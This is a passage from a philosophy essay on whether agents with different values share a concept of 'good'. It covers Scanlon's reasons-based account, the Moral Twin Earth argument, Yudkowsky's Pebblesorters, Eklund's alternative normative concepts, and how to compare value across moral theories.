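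In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls drew much the same distinction between the concept of justice and conceptions of it. People with opposed political views can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between their competing claims. They have different conceptions because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Similarly, hedonism and list theories are rival conceptions of what is good for people.

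The concept is formal in a stronger sense than the preference theory is. The preference theory gives a method for finding out what is good for Ruth, while Scanlon's account, which desire theorists, hedonists and list theorists can all accept, does not.

It can also be hard to tell whether people are disagreeing about a concept or about what falls under it. A theatregoer thinks a good play has rounded characters, believable dialogue and wit. An avant-garde director thinks audiences have more reason to want something that disturbs them. Scanlon points out that the director could deny that the theatregoer's favourites are good plays, or she could concede that they are good plays in the conventional sense but say that this isn't what audiences should look for. Her complaint is the same either way, because it is about what people have reason to want.

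The best-known objection to these theories is that some reasons to favour a thing have nothing to do with how good it is. If a demon will torture you unless you admire a saucer of mud, you have a strong reason to admire it, but the threat doesn't make the mud any better. Scanlon answers that only reasons from the relevant point of view count. A demon's threat could make a hammer good for appeasing demons without making it a good hammer.

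This is less clear for "good for". Suppose a man believes that he ought to suffer for his sins. If he were right, he would have a reason to want his life to go badly, but suffering still wouldn't be good for him. Scanlon replies that the man would have a reason to do what morality demands, not one based on what his life is like for him, though Scanlon admits that the distinction is less clear here than it is with hammers.

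Another difficulty is that such accounts move the question from "good" to "reason" or "fitting". On Scanlon's account, Ruth and Omar share a concept of good if they share a concept of a reason. Two neighbours who argue with each other at council meetings presumably share one, but it is less obvious that agents who have never had contact do.

### Moral Twin Earth

Moore argued that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant" or anything similar, because someone can understand the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" and still doubt the answer. If the words meant the same thing, that doubt would be impossible, just as nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried.

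In the 1980s Richard Boyd and other philosophers, known as the Cornell realists, found a way round this. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, and it referred to H₂O because H₂O guided their use of it. The Cornell realists thought that "good" might likewise refer to whatever complicated natural property guides our use of the word, even if nobody can define that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* compares this property to health, which has no single visible mark but recognisable causes and effects.

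In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment, which goes as follows.

1. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. The inhabitants call it "water". They aren't making a mistake, because their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. A visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" doesn't really disagree with them.
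2. Now imagine Moral Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that different properties guide people's use of moral words. In a version by Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall. People on the other planet apply it to actions they could will as a universal law.
3. On both planets people use the word in the same way to praise, to blame and to decide what to do.
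4. If "good" refers to whatever guides its use, it refers to different things on the two planets. Suppose an Earthling says that a lie that makes everyone happier is good, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. Both are right, and they don't disagree, just as in the case of water.
5. But it seems much more natural to say that they do disagree, and that they have different moral beliefs rather than different meanings.
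6. So "good" doesn't refer to whatever guides its use.

Some critics accept that the two people don't disagree, and argue that they only seem to because readers overlook details of the case. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends Horgan and Timmons against these critics. Others suggest that some properties are especially easy to refer to, so both planets' words could refer to the same property even though they are used differently. One community would then be misapplying its own word much of the time.

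Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the reaction in step 5 but denies that it is evidence of what moral words mean. English speakers' judgements are evidence about English because they know the language, but nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Dowell treats a theory of meaning as empirical, more like biology than a theory of knowledge. The reaction would be evidence if learning a word gave people implicit knowledge of what it would apply to in every possible environment, but Dowell thinks learning a word requires far less.

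That seems a serious problem for step 6, but an argument about words can't remove the practical conflict. If people from the two planets ran a hospital together, they would still have to decide whether doctors could lie to patients. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli 2002) suggests that moral judgements might describe natural properties, while the final "ought" before someone acts only expresses an attitude. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling could then both be right about what is "good" in their own languages and still be in conflict over what to do.

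### The pebble sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members think sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat. Correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct. They approve of heaps of 23 and 29. A great leader once made a heap of 91 (7 times 13), and his people took centuries to realise it was incorrect. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 (19 times 103). The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

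The two countries really disagreed about heaps of 1957 pebbles, and one side was wrong, because their word "correct" tracks whether a number is prime. It is less clear that the Pebblesorters disagree with us. If "correct" refers to primality, we can agree with them about which heaps are correct and not care. They also don't have false beliefs about kindness or happiness, since they aren't talking about what we call good. On this view, they want different things from us but don't disagree with us about what is good.

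Horgan and Timmons's example suggests that agents with different values can share a concept of good. The Pebblesorters use the word "correct" to decide what to do, much as we use "good" and "ought". If this role determines how we should translate the word, then the Pebblesorters believe that making prime heaps is the best thing anyone can do, and we think they are wrong.

The view that there is no disagreement seems right about the heaps, but it is less convincing when the Pebblesorters' plans affect someone else. Suppose they want to take apart a sea wall for its stones. Everyone agrees that the new heaps would be prime and that the village behind the wall would flood. Anyone who holds this view must describe the dispute as a conflict of aims, like that between two football teams who both want the ball. That may be correct, but then neither side could win the argument by showing that the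 other was mistaken about what is good.

An agent can share the Pebblesorters' concept of correctness, in the sense of knowing what it applies to, without sharing their aims. In the story, the Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligence, and most of them aren't worried because they assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. One reader commented that a superintelligence would easily work out that they were talking about primes. It probably would, but many readers of the story can work this out too, and it doesn't make them want to sort pebbles.

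### Eklund's alternative concepts

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether two concepts could have the same practical role and still pick out different things. A concept's practical role is roughly what people do with it. For example, when people conclude that they ought to do something, that normally settles the matter, and they criticise others who don't do what they ought. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Eklund calls two concepts "conflicting alternatives" if they have the same role but ascribe different properties.

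*Choosing Normative Concepts*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the worry with a character called Bad Guy. If his "ought" were only a rule in a horrible game he enjoys, we could criticise him for playing it. But suppose his "ought" guides his life as ours guides our lives, and applies to very different actions. If we tell him that he ought not to do what he is doing, he can agree that this is true in our sense of "ought" and add that, in his sense, he ought to do exactly that.

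If we tell someone whose concept of good differs from ours that people ought to use our concept, we are relying on our own "ought", and he can defend his concept in the same way using his. Golub, in *Quasi-Naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, observes that the other side can match any claim we make for our concepts with an equally justified claim for theirs. This is particularly uncomfortable for moral realists, who hoped that the facts themselves would favour one way of living over another.

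Golub thinks the most promising reply is that conflicting alternatives are impossible, because concepts with the same role must refer to the same thing. Bad Guy would then be talking about the same thing as us, and at least one of us would be wrong. But this needs an explanation, because it isn't obvious how a concept's role in settling decisions could determine which actions it applies to when Bad Guy uses it to settle them so differently from us.

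Another reply is that a concept's role isn't what makes it normative. A review in the *Philosophical Review*, *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), suggests that realists should look instead at how we represent normativity in thought, as having built-in authority to guide us. This way of representing it may also determine what normative concepts refer to. But Bad Guy could say that his "ought" seems authoritative too, so a realist would need to explain why both concepts would refer to the same thing.

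One could also accept that many sets of normative concepts are equally good. Justin Clarke-Doane develops a challenge of this kind by comparison with mathematics, and Eklund considers it effectively the same as his own. Some geometries allow exactly one parallel to a line through a given point, and others allow none or many. Mathematicians can study all of them and choose whichever suits their purpose. But someone deciding how to live can't follow every "ought" at once, and learning that each is correct in its own terms doesn't help them choose.

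If conflicting concepts of good are possible, two agents could both do what they call best without either making a mistake. A common currency of good would then have to use one agent's concept or the other's. If such concepts are impossible, the two agents are at least answering the same question, though one of them may be badly wrong about the answer.

### A shared concept without a shared measure

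Even if everyone uses "good" to mean what there is reason to favour, it doesn't follow that goodness comes in amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one horror film can be scarier than another even if scariness is not a measurable quantity. Scanlon proposed his account partly to get away from the idea that goodness is a quantity for people to maximise.

The encyclopedia defines "better for" in terms of reasons. The meadow is better for Ruth than the pitch if the reasons to choose the meadow on her behalf outweigh the reasons to choose the pitch. This definition ranks the options for Ruth and, separately, for Omar. But it provides no way to weigh reasons on Ruth's behalf against reasons on Omar's, which the officer would have to do to find out which of them has more at stake.

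Moral theories raise the same problem. Suppose the officer promised Ruth that the meadow would stay, and now learns that a pitch would make the residents happier overall. The officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only happiness matters and a 40 per cent chance that keeping promises matters more in a case like this. Both theories rank actions by the strength of the reasons for them. On the happiness theory, the case for building the pitch is stronger by 4 units. On the promise theory, the case for keeping the meadow is stronger by 5. Multiplying each figure by the probability of its theory gives 2.4 for the pitch and 2 for the meadow.

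If we halve all the numbers in the happiness theory, the pitch scores 1.2, which is less than the meadow. The choice of scale is as arbitrary here as it was for Ada and Ben. The officer could use one of the rules from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, but she would have to defend it here too.

The theories can both be about the strength of reasons without having a common unit, just as two maps of an island can both show distances without having a scale. Someone with the maps could work out their scales by measuring the actual distance from the harbour to the lighthouse. The officer can't do anything similar, because at most one of the theories is true, and there are no reasons of the kind the other describes for her to measure.

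She may do better if the theories partly agree. Suppose a council gives equal probability to hedonism and to a list theory that counts both pleasure and friendship as goods. On the list theory, a full life has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of friendship, while a hedonist counts only the pleasure. The council can pay for concerts that give someone 4 units of pleasure, or for a scheme that gives them 10 units of friendship but no extra pleasure.

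| What the council assumes is worth the same on both theories | Concerts | Friendship scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of pleasure | 4 | 5 |
| A full life | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the concerts are worth 4 on either theory, and the scheme is worth 0 to a hedonist and 10 to a list theorist, which averages 5. In the second row, a full life has to be worth 10 on both theories, so the council halves all the list theorist's numbers. The concerts are then worth 4 to the hedonist and 2 to the list theorist, and the scheme is worth 0 and 5.

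The rows differ in whether someone who adds friendship to the list thinks more is at stake in a life than a hedonist does, or thinks pleasure is a smaller part of what is at stake. A particular list theorist might have a view about this, but the theory as stated only gives pleasure and friendship equal weights, which is compatible with both. The hedonist and the list theorist could agree about what "good for" means and about everything the concerts and the scheme would do, and still have no way to settle which row the council should use.
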